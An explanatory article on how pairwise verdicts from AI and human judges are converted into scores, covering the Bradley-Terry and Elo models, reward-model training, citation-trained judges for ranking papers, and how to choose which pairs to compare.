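# Turning Pairwise Preference Judgments into Scores: Tournaments and Rating Models for AI Judges

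## What a pairwise judge produces and what a score adds

Pairwise comparison measures things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of an essay or the promise of a research idea. A judge picks the better of two items rather than grading each one separately, and a statistical model turns many such verdicts into a score for each item. Psychologists and chess federations used the method for decades before researchers applied it to language models. The judges were people at first, but increasingly the judge is another language model.

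### A judge, a pool and a shortlist

Suppose the organisers of a conference have several thousand submissions and want to find the best tenth. They have a judge, a model that reads two papers and picks the better one, sometimes with a probability. Each paper is an item to be scored, and the full set of papers being compared is the pool.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *From Replication to Redesign*. Their judge was GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. In their largest test, it compared random pairs drawn from 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They turned its verdicts into scores, ranked the papers, and accepted the top 2,235, the same number that human reviewers had accepted. Organisers who wanted only the best tenth could cut the same list at 716th place. When the same model instead rated papers one at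 a time from 1 to 10, most ratings were around 6 or 7, so they did little to separate the papers.

A single verdict records little more than which of two items the judge picked. Scientific Judge, a model trained in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and ends with a line such as "Answer: A". In one case it compared a paper on an optimisation algorithm with a paper on generating training data, published a week apart. Its reasoning was that optimisation methods stay useful for longer, and it correctly picked the first paper as the more cited. The rating model applied afterwards uses only the letter, not the reasoning. Studies with human judges record similarly little. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) describes a row of data as the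 two items, the winner and the judge.

The wording of the question determines what the eventual score measures. Tong and colleagues asked which paper had more citations, while Zhang and colleagues asked which one better met a set of reviewing criteria. Two judges given the same pool of papers, each with one of these questions, could produce different rankings without either being wrong.

### From verdicts to a table of wins

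A judge that compares each pair 15 times among three papers, A, B and C, produces 45 verdicts. These fit in a small table, where each cell shows how often the row's paper beat the column's paper.

| | Beat A | Beat B | Beat C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| **B** | 5 | – | 10 | 15 |
| **C** | 3 | 5 | – | 8 |

The judge preferred A to C twelve times and C to A three times. Such inconsistency can occur when a model samples its reasoning afresh on every run. Ranking these three papers still doesn't require a statistical model, because every pair was compared the same number of times and counting wins is enough. Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (first published in German in the late 1920s) opens by describing the chess tournaments of the day, in which each player met every other a fixed number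 of times and the number of games won determined the ranking.

The conference pool, by contrast, has 7,158 papers, which make about 25.6 million possible pairs, so even 100,000 comparisons cover only 0.4% of them. Each paper is then in about 28 comparisons on average, against randomly chosen opponents. A paper that won 18 of its 28 comparisons may be no better than one that won 14, because it may have faced weaker opponents. For two papers on either side of the cut, there is probably no verdict that compares them directly.

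The problem is worse with too few comparisons. A thousand comparisons involve at most 2,000 papers, which leaves more than 5,000 with no record. Zhang and colleagues found that selection based on a thousand comparisons was close to accepting papers at random, judged by the citations the accepted papers later received. Selection improved steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons and then levelled off.

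A score fills the gaps by placing all the papers on one scale. If X usually beats Y, and Y usually beats Z, the scores give an estimate of how X would fare against Z even if the judge never compared them. They also show how far apart papers are, so the organisers can tell whether the 716th and 717th papers differ by a lot or by almost nothing. How much of this a user needs depends on the decision. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026), a model compares a chosen fraction of the possible pairs, and the papers above a preset rank are accepted. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using the ranking only to find the papers near the borderline and send the extra human reviews there, which requires just a coarse ordering.

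### Where the method came from

The idea that inconsistent verdicts could yield a scale goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone noticed that an observer who compares the same two items, such as handwriting specimens, on different occasions will not always pick the same one. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the items are. Two specimens are far apart if one wins 99% of the time and close if it wins 55% of the time.

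He assumed that each specimen's apparent excellence varies around a typical value, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and he used the size of that variation as his unit of distance. Under his simplest assumptions, that all specimens vary equally and independently, a specimen that wins two-thirds of its comparisons with another lies about 0.61 units above it. He also required that the attribute being compared be stated before anything else.

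Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, reached a similar model from chess. He wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others, which made total wins an unfair guide. According to the statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo also proved that total wins and fitted strengths give the same order if everyone plays everyone equally often and the results do not split the players into groups where one group never loses to the other. Little work followed for about 25 years. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, apparently unaware of Zermelo's paper, arrived at the same model, now called the Bradley-Terry model. Arpad Elo built a chess rating system on the same basis, simplified so that officials could keep up with large numbers of players whose abilities changed. American chess adopted it in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation in the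 early 1970s.

Researchers were late to apply these methods to language models. In May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published a leaderboard that gave chatbots chess-style ratings based on votes from visitors to a website. The next month, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added a second column of scores, graded by GPT-4, in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). By December the site had more than 130,000 votes, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a change from chess-style running updates to the Bradley–Terry model to make the ratings more stable. The statistics were almost a century old by the time of the paper-ranking studies of 2025 and 2026, but the judge was now a language model that could read thousands of papers without tiring.

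### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one number, its strength, written θ. The probability that item i beats item j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θj − θi))

When the strengths are equal, the exponential equals 1 and the probability is one half. As i becomes stronger relative to j, the exponential shrinks and the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, the ratio of expected wins to expected losses. The odds that i beats j are exp(θi − θj), so the gap in strength is the logarithm of the odds.

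Strengths in log-odds are small decimals, so many leaderboards convert them to the Elo scale. They multiply each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

| Gap in strength | Odds | Win rate of the stronger item | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 35 |
| 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 120 |
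| 1.00 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 241 |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 400 |

Because gaps in strength add, odds multiply: if one item is a two-to-one favourite over a second, and the second is a two-to-one favourite over a third, the model makes the first a four-to-one favourite over the third. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this rule, together with the requirement that stronger items do better, is enough to derive the whole formula. The rule is a strong assumption. A judge with circular preferences violates it, and no set of strengths can reproduce that judge's verdicts. Replacing Thurstone's normal curve with the logistic curve above matters much less, since the same paper notes that the two usually give very similar fits.

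Only differences in strength have meaning. Adding 5 to every θ leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so whoever fits the model has to choose a zero point. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set one model's strength to zero and measured the others relative to it. The software that Kinnear and colleagues used centres the scores near zero. Others add 1,000 for presentation. Doubling every θ, however, would double every gap and change the predictions, so the unit can't be chosen as freely as the zero point.

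In late November 2026, the top three models on the Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had 1527, 1520 and 1513 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The 7-point gap between first and second place amounts to a predicted win rate of 51% for the leader. The model in 22nd place, at 1488, trails the leader by 39 points, but its predicted win rate against the leader is still about 44%. IT之家 also cautions against comparing scores between the Arena's separate boards, each of which is a pool with its own zero.

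### Scoring an item and scoring a system

The Arena scores models rather than individual answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. Because the next visitor asks something else and models write a new answer to every prompt, a model's score averages over a great many pairs of answers, most of which appear only once.

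The amount of data behind each score differs accordingly. An earlier edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* reported that in early September 2026 one Anthropic model had 1505 points, plus or minus 4, based on 72,099 votes. A paper in the ICLR pool had only about 28 comparisons, even after the judge had made 100,000 in total. Smaller contests between systems fall in between. *ProReviewer* (2026) compares seven AI systems that write peer reviews and scores them on an Elo-like scale set around 1,000, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Its own system scored 1272 for how well its reviews are supported by evidence from the paper under review, with a 95% interval from 1214 to 1346.

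A more fundamental difference is where the randomness comes from. Two chatbots trade wins because prompts and voters vary, and one may be better at code and the other at poetry. Two papers are fixed texts, so if the same judge reads them twice in the same order, any change in the verdict has to come from the judge. A judge that runs without random sampling may return the same verdict every time, and it is then unclear what a win probability of 67% means. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) raises this question about treating each prompt and its response as a player, rather than each chatbot, as in the older use of the Bradley-Terry model.

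Success at ranking systems is weak evidence that a judge can rank individual items. Suppose a judge picks the worse answer in a third of close cases, more or less at random. Over 10,000 prompts those errors mostly cancel, and the ranking of systems can come out right. But if an organiser uses the same judge to choose individual papers from a few comparisons each, there are too few comparisons for the errors to cancel reliably. A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer texts, does not cancel in either case.

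### The order of the work

Turning a pool of papers into a defensible shortlist takes a series of choices, each of which limits the next. The organisers first train a judge on examples of preferences, or prompt a general model. They then choose which pairs it will compare, since there are too many to compare them all. They turn the results into scores by fitting a strength for each paper or using a simpler rule, and correct for biases unrelated to quality, such as favouring whichever paper comes first. They check for circular preferences, which a single scale cannot represent, and estimate how much the scores would change if the judging were repeated. Then they compare the scores with evidence from outside the tournament, including the results of grading each paper separately. These steps should come before the organisers select the best tenth, carry the scores over to next year's pool, or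 use them as a reward for training another model.

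## Training a judge on pairwise preferences

The conference organisers could prompt a general model to compare papers, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini, or train a judge on pairs where they already know which paper is better. Training can teach the judge a standard that nobody has put into words, as a prompt would require. The judge learns to favour whatever the labels measured, such as citations.

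### Reward models

A reward model takes one item and returns one number, r. This kind of judge became common in chatbot training. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices to score single answers, and developers train the chatbot towards high scores.

Pairs are necessary only during training. The model scores the two items separately, and the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the known winner wins. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

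loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r in place of θ. Minimising the average loss over all pairs is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows.

Suppose the model gives the winner a score of 2.0 and the loser 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability is σ(1.0) = 0.731 and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269. A training step therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the size of the slope. If the scores were reversed, the gap would be −1.0, the loss 1.313 and the slope −0.731. If the winner led by 4.0, the slope would be only −0.018. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or barely separates.

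Bradley–Terry strengths have one arbitrary zero point for the whole pool, but a reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt has a separate one for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. For example, one model might score two answers to a cooking question at 2 and 1, and two answers to a coding question also at 2 and 1. A second model that scores the cooking answers at 7 and 6 and the coding answers the same as before fits the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons can't establish whether the better cooking answer beats the better coding answer.

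The same thing happens with papers if both papers in every training pair come from the same field and year. Adding a constant to all the scores for one field and year then leaves the predicted preferences within those pairs unchanged. If the reward model gives a computer-vision paper a higher score than a theory paper, the organisers can't treat that as evidence that the computer-vision paper is better unless some training pairs included one paper from each field.

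A reward model can score papers that nobody has compared, which the basic Bradley–Terry model cannot do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton) contrasts the two uses. Chatbot Arena's 130 models each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate a separate strength for each. In reward-model training, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. This still works because r is a function of the text, so a comparison involving one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers. The paper proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the estimated scores approach the true ones, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows.

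### Whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry form

The pairwise loss makes the same assumptions as the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are not circular. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists the assumptions that one number captures each item's appeal and that preferences don't depend on who is judging. Real preferences often violate these assumptions.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry form to pick the best answer. It only has to get the order right, because any increasing transformation of the true scores picks the same answer. They instead label every winner 1 and every loser 0, train an ordinary classifier on single items, and use its log-odds as the score. That score reflects how likely an item is to beat a random opponent.

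The comparison between classifiers and Bradley–Terry models covered more than 12,000 training runs, with six base models and two sets of prompts. An existing reward model labeled the pairs in place of human annotators, and it made more mistakes when the two answers were close in quality. Each newly trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers, and the existing model scored that choice. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Real annotators may make different mistakes, so the 10% figure is only a rough guide.

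The order may be enough for organisers who want only a shortlist. If they also want to know how clear the cut at 716th place is, they need score gaps that translate into win rates, which an order-preserving score does not guarantee. There are also options beyond these two methods. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry form is a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

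### Comparative judges

A comparative judge reads both items together, as GPT-4o mini did with the ICLR papers. It can weigh one paper's weakness against the other's strength, but turning its verdicts into scores requires a tournament and a rating model.

| | Reward model | Comparative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One item | Two items |
| Output | A score | A winner, sometimes with a probability |
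| Work for 7,158 papers | 7,158 readings | Up to 25.6 million comparisons |
| Effect of swapping the order | None | Can change the verdict |
| Circular preferences | Impossible | Possible |

A reward model takes much less compute for a large pool. But its consistency doesn't prove that it is accurate, because a model that scores papers by length would also be perfectly consistent. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* treats the two approaches as complementary, with single-item reading better for examining a paper's content in depth and comparison better for placing it among other research. Its system uses comparison in both training and ranking, and the paper reports better results than earlier systems that used comparison in only one of these stages or scored papers directly.

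### Scientific Judge

Scientific Judge is a comparative judge trained on citations. Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv through 2024. They paired papers from the same subcategory with similar publication dates and labelled the more cited paper as the winner. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics and 10% in computer science.

The judge was trained with group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. For each pair, the model writes eight separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a choice of A or B. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. To weight each output, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight choices are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight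 of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes outputs with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. A pair on which all eight choices agree provides no learning signal, because every reward equals the average. The reward depends only on the final letter, so training doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound.

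The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly in both orders, before and after training. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.2 | 79.9 |
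| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6 | – |

Larger models did better within the Qwen2.5 family, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. The base model also mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B ended almost 19 points below the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The trained 30B model finished 1.1 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, but on 1,000 pairs a lead that small could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 was four points better in computer science, while the trained model was ahead in mathematics and physics. The result is still useful to anyone with a large pool of items to rank, because a much smaller open model matched a leading general one on this task.

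### What the swapped-order rule does to accuracy

The smallest untrained model's 5.3% score looks far worse than guessing because of the scoring rule. Tong and colleagues showed every pair twice, with the papers swapped, and counted it as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. A model that always picks the first paper scores 0%. One that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that guesses but picks the same paper after the swap scores 50%.

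The rule therefore measures both the ability to identify the better paper and the ability to ignore the order. If a share s of pairs is correct in both orders, ordinary accuracy averaged over the two orders lies between s and (1 + s)/2. The lower limit applies if the model gets every remaining pair wrong in both orders, and the upper limit if it gets each of them right in one. Ordinary accuracy is therefore between 82.7% and 91.4% for the trained 30B model. For the untrained 1.5B model, it is between 5.3% and 52.7%, which is consistent with a model that has no information about citations and nearly always gives the same letter.

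Training raised that small model to 61.9%, a gain of almost 57 points. Becoming consistent would alone have raised it to about 50%, so most of the gain may have come from losing its position bias. The larger models started out more consistent, so their gains are easier to attribute to better judgement. Published accuracies may not be directly comparable if some studies counted one order and others counted both.

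### Newer papers, other measures and other fields

Tong and colleagues then tested the judge on material unlike its training data, again requiring a correct choice in both orders.

| Test | Pairs | 4B, before and after | 30B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Online attention (Altmetric) | 599 | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |
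| Biology preprints (bioRxiv) | 160 | 53.1 → 56.3 | 65.0 → 70.6 |

Training added 11.9 points to each model's score on the 194 pairs of papers published between September and December 2025, after both base models were released. This suggests that the judge isn't simply remembering famous papers. The labels for the 2025 papers came from citations counted in July 2026, at most 19 months after publication, so they measure early attention rather than lasting influence.

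The ICLR result is the most relevant to conference organisers and the easiest to overinterpret. The researchers removed papers with unsure or divided reviewers, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by average rating. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge's 88.5% accuracy on these pairs shows that it can tell very good submissions from very bad ones, but not how well it would compare two papers just either side of the acceptance line.

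To test transfer between fields, the team trained separate judges on computer-science pairs alone. In physics, the 4B model rose from 51.8% to 60.6%, compared with 74.1% after training on all fields. Some of what the judge learned therefore carried over, and the gap may partly reflect the size of the computer-science set, which was only about a tenth as large. Transfer was weakest in biology, where the 4B model gained five pairs out of 160, too few to rule out chance.

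Tong and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether the judge relied on cues other than the research itself. A well-known author or a fashionable topic can attract citations whatever the quality of the work. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor, appeared in the same quarter and belonged to the same subcategory. The other used 245 pairs on closely related topics, chosen by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Both Qwen3 models gained between 8.3 and 11.8 points on these tests, so fame and broad topic cannot account for all of the improvement. Differences between co-authors or a writing style that attracts readers could still matter, and the researchers accept that their controls can't remove every bias in citations.

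### Where the labels come from

Because citations are plentiful, Tong and colleagues could obtain 720,341 pairs without collecting anyone's opinions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations are a poor guide to judgement at the time of decision, because they take years to build up, depend on the prestige of the journal and the author's network, and are unknown to the reviewer.

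Gong and colleagues instead used the standing of the journal that published each article as the label. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to sort pitches into four journal tiers. They trained the models on single pitches, but also tested one of them, GPT-4.1, on pairs of management pitches. It picked the pitch from the higher tier in 253 of 300 pairs, or 84.3%, up from 76.0% before training. A model can thus improve at comparing items without being trained on comparisons. Journal tiers have their own weakness as labels, since an editor's choice also reflects fashion and the journal's habits.

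Reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked for Scientific Judge, but in this study it did worse than training models directly to output the tier. On the four-tier task in management, it reached 40.3%, while direct training reached 55.0% to 59.2%. The two studies differ in task, labels and amount of data, so the contrast does not show which method suits pairwise judges, but it is a reason for organisers to try direct training first because it is simpler.

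Reviewers' scores are closer to the decision a conference has to make. For *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 11,000 submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, with their public review scores. They sampled 15,000 training pairs of papers on similar topics. They gave a large model each pair with the correct answer, had it write out reasoning that led to that answer, and trained smaller models to imitate the reasoning. On 269 new pairs, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 51% to 71% at picking the paper with the higher overall rating, and the 14B model improved from 51% to 76%. GPT-5 reached 82% without this training, though a small trained judge may be cheaper.

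Individual reviewers disagree a lot, which limits the quality of such labels. Gong and colleagues asked 48 journal editors and board members to place management pitches in the four tiers. Their exact agreement was only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a measure that gives credit for near misses was 0.31. The experts roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. This favours labels based on comparisons, which don't require people to agree on where "strong" ends and "exceptional" begins.

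A fourth source is experts' direct votes on pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected these for AI safety research proposals in *TASTE*. The researchers who rated the proposals discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the benchmark kept only the preferences they held with strong confidence. Even so, estimated agreement between humans was 77%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. This procedure left only 92 pairs, enough for a rough test but far too few to train a judge like Tong's.

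### Matching the two papers in a pair

Raw labels often reflect something other than quality. For example, a paper from 2015 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2023, and some fields cite far more than others. A judge trained on random pairs could do well by favouring old papers in fields that cite heavily. Tong and colleagues removed most of this advantage by pairing papers by subcategory and date.

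Review scores need a different correction because some conferences score more generously than others. Wang and colleagues subtracted each conference's average score from its papers' scores and added back the overall average. On their 0–5 scale, the average rating was 2.918 at NeurIPS 2024, 2.740 at ICLR 2024 and 2.825 overall. A rating of 3.0 therefore becomes 2.907 for a NeurIPS paper and 3.085 for an ICLR paper, so the ICLR paper wins the comparison. The correction assumes that the papers at each conference are equally good on average. If NeurIPS attracted better papers that year, their corrected scores would be too low relative to those of ICLR papers.

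Presentation can also reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues rewrote every paper as a summary of its target, main advance, methods and experiments, because language models tend to favour ideas described in more detail. Gong and colleagues removed the results, the journal name and the authors' names. These steps make it harder for a judge to succeed for the wrong reasons, but they also discard evidence, so a judge trained on summaries cannot learn to spot a flawed proof.

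If strict matching means that both papers in every training pair come from the same subcategory, the judge gets no training in comparing a robotics paper with a theory paper. It will have to make such comparisons in a tournament with a mixed conference pool. The organisers could add some cross-topic pairs, labelled by reviewers who applied the same criteria to both papers.

### Close pairs and wide gaps

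If one paper has 20 citations and another has 19, the difference is mostly luck. Tong and colleagues therefore kept a training pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 doesn't because the difference is only 20%. The main test set required a larger difference, at least 32 citations and 50% of the higher count. Its accuracy figures therefore exclude near ties, which were also left out of training, and many of the closer pairs that were used in training.

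A reward model trained only on pairs with wide quality gaps can make unreliable predictions about near ties. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three items. In the training data, A beats C with probability 0.99, and C beats B with probability 0.02. A and B are both far better than C, and the data does not compare them with each other. Adding the log-odds gives A a 67% chance of beating B. Suppose that two training runs reproduce the first probability as 0.9999 and 0.9801, each an error of about 1%. Both runs fit the training data closely, but the first implies that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second implies 50%.

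The theoretical results of Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion, since small errors in predicted probability become large errors in score when one item nearly always wins. Their experiments show that pairs can also be too close. They scored ten answers to each prompt and built training pairs either from the two middle-ranked answers or from the best and worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the choice of answers, because close pairs are often labelled wrongly. Random pairs of answers to the same prompt were nearly as close as the middle pairs. Comparing answers to different prompts widened the gaps and gave better reward models. It also supplies the comparisons needed to put different prompts on one scale.

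Close pairs are therefore worth keeping when their labels are reliable. The organisers might keep pairs near the acceptance line on which several reviewers independently agreed. A difference of one citation is too small to give a reliable label.

A comparative judge trained by reinforcement learning also tends to be overconfident about near ties. Suppose the available information can predict the winner of a certain kind of pair only 60% of the time. A judge that picks the likelier winner in 60% of its runs is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that picks it every time is right with probability 0.60. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore favours picking the likelier winner every time, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains this. The reward model's logarithmic loss, by contrast, is lowest when the predicted probability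 is 60%. Ten identical answers from such a comparative judge on one pair therefore don't show that the gap is wide.

Errors seem to be most common between papers with similar ratings. Wang and colleagues found that the pairs GPT-5 misjudged on overall rating differed by an average of only 0.11 points on the five-point scale. The judge is therefore likely to have the most trouble separating papers competing for the last places on a shortlist.

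### One researcher's taste

Citations, journals and review panels combine many people's opinions, but two good researchers can reasonably want different things. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) tries to learn the preferences of seven quantum-algorithm researchers from 15 comparisons each. That is far too little data to retrain a language model, so the method leaves the model unchanged. The model scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. A small formula then multiplies the differences between two proposals' scores by one researcher's weights and adds a few conditional rules. If one proposal is a point ahead on novelty and the other a point ahead on generality, someone who puts more weight on novelty will prefer the first.

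The weights start from values fitted to a general population and move towards the individual's choices. The method scored 0.693 on ten new pairs per researcher, where a pair counted only if it was correct in both orders and confident choices had more weight. Placing the same 15 comparisons in a prompt scored 0.479. Most of the advantage came from the starting point, since the population weights alone scored 0.680. Personalisation added 0.013, which is too small a gain on 70 test pairs to count as evidence that it worked. Starting from Scientific Judge instead lowered the final score to 0.644, which suggests that preferences learned from citations were a less suitable base for these researchers.

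Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, so no single set of scores can agree with both, however many comparisons it draws on. A judge trained on their pooled choices would treat the disagreement as noise and give the proposals in each pair similar scores, although neither researcher thought they were close.

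## Choosing which pairs to compare

A round robin compares every item with every other item once, which takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n items. Doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Twenty chatbots make 190 pairs, and 150 search results make 11,175. The 25.6 million pairs in the ICLR pool would take 296 days at one comparison a second. Showing each pair in both orders, to guard against position bias, doubles the number of comparisons.

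Every scheme that takes less work than comparing all the pairs skips most of them. Which pairs to skip depends on how much each comparison would add to what the organisers already know, and on whether they want a full ranking, a shortlist or a single winner.

### How much information one comparison carries

Organisers learn little from a comparison whose result they could have predicted. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one item beats another with probability p, a single verdict carries this much information about the gap between their strengths:

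I = p(1 − p)

The win probability p rises with the rating gap at a slope of p(1 − p). The variance of one verdict, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is also p(1 − p). The information in a verdict is the slope squared divided by the variance, which is again p(1 − p). An even match gives 0.25, the maximum, and a 90–10 match gives only 0.09.

An item's total information is the sum of the information from each of its comparisons. In *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, a study of comparative judgement in education, Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022) calculate the standard error of an item's strength as 1 divided by the square root of this total. The table uses this formula for an item whose opponents have known strengths.

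| Win rate of the stronger item | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 67% | 0.22 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 44 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 404 |

This is why it helps to pair items of similar strength. The match needn't be exact, since a pair in which one item is favored two to one provides only a ninth less information than an even pair. Most of the reduction in comparisons comes from avoiding lopsided pairs, so its size depends on how far apart the items are. If strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a random pair provides about 0.18 units of information on average, and perfect matching would reduce the number of comparisons by about a quarter. With a standard deviation of 2, the average falls to 0.12 and the reduction rises to about half.

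The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. A bias towards the paper shown first rarely changes the verdict when one paper is far better, but it can decide a close comparison. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) compared their judge's verdicts with those of human annotators in *SABER-MATH*, a benchmark for mathematical search. Agreement was 78.0% over all the sampled pairs and 86.3% for pairs at least 50 places apart in a ranking of 150. Close comparisons are the most informative in theory, but this judge and the annotators disagreed most often on them.

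### Round robins and random pairs

A round robin suits a small pool of systems. Every system is compared with every other, so none benefits from facing weaker opponents, and the results don't depend on which pairs are chosen. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran one for 20 chatbots on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. They had each pair of answers judged twice in each order, which comes to about 612,000 calls to the judge. That is affordable for a leaderboard, but 150 systems would need about sixty times as many calls.

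The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to draw pairs at random, but this leaves some items with too few. With 100,000 draws from the ICLR pool, roughly one paper in fifty appears fewer than 18 times, against an average of 28. Equalising the counts avoids this. Verhavert and colleagues describe a common method from education that pairs the items that have appeared least often so far with items they have not yet been compared with.

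To choose among candidate solutions to programming problems, *OpenDeepThink* (2026) gives each candidate the same number of comparisons. Its judge compares each one with four random others and never repeats a pair within a generation. No comparison depends on an earlier result, so they can all run at the same time.

An earlier meta-analysis, which Verhavert and colleagues cite, gives a rough idea of how many comparisons human judges need when pairs are chosen at random. Reaching a scale separation reliability of 0.70, meaning that an estimated 70% of the variance in scores is not measurement error, took at least 14 comparisons per item. Reaching 0.90 took 37. For the ICLR pool, those rates come to about 50,000 and 132,000 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' paper selection stopped improving between those totals, at about 100,000. A different judge or a more uniform pool could need more.

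### A fixed baseline

Many chatbot benchmarks compare every system with one fixed baseline. This takes only n−1 matches for n systems, and each new system adds just one. But the baseline fills one of the two places in every comparison, which leaves only half the places for the other systems. If all the systems are equally strong, the estimated gap between two non-baseline systems has twice the variance it would have in a round robin with the same total number of comparisons.

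Lopsided matches make this worse. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the baseline on a benchmark of 750 prompts. Using a single baseline took 16,500 comparisons, against 173,250 for all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model from Google. The ranking it produced ordered only about 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full round robin. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the pool, which produced a ranking with about 21 pairs reversed.

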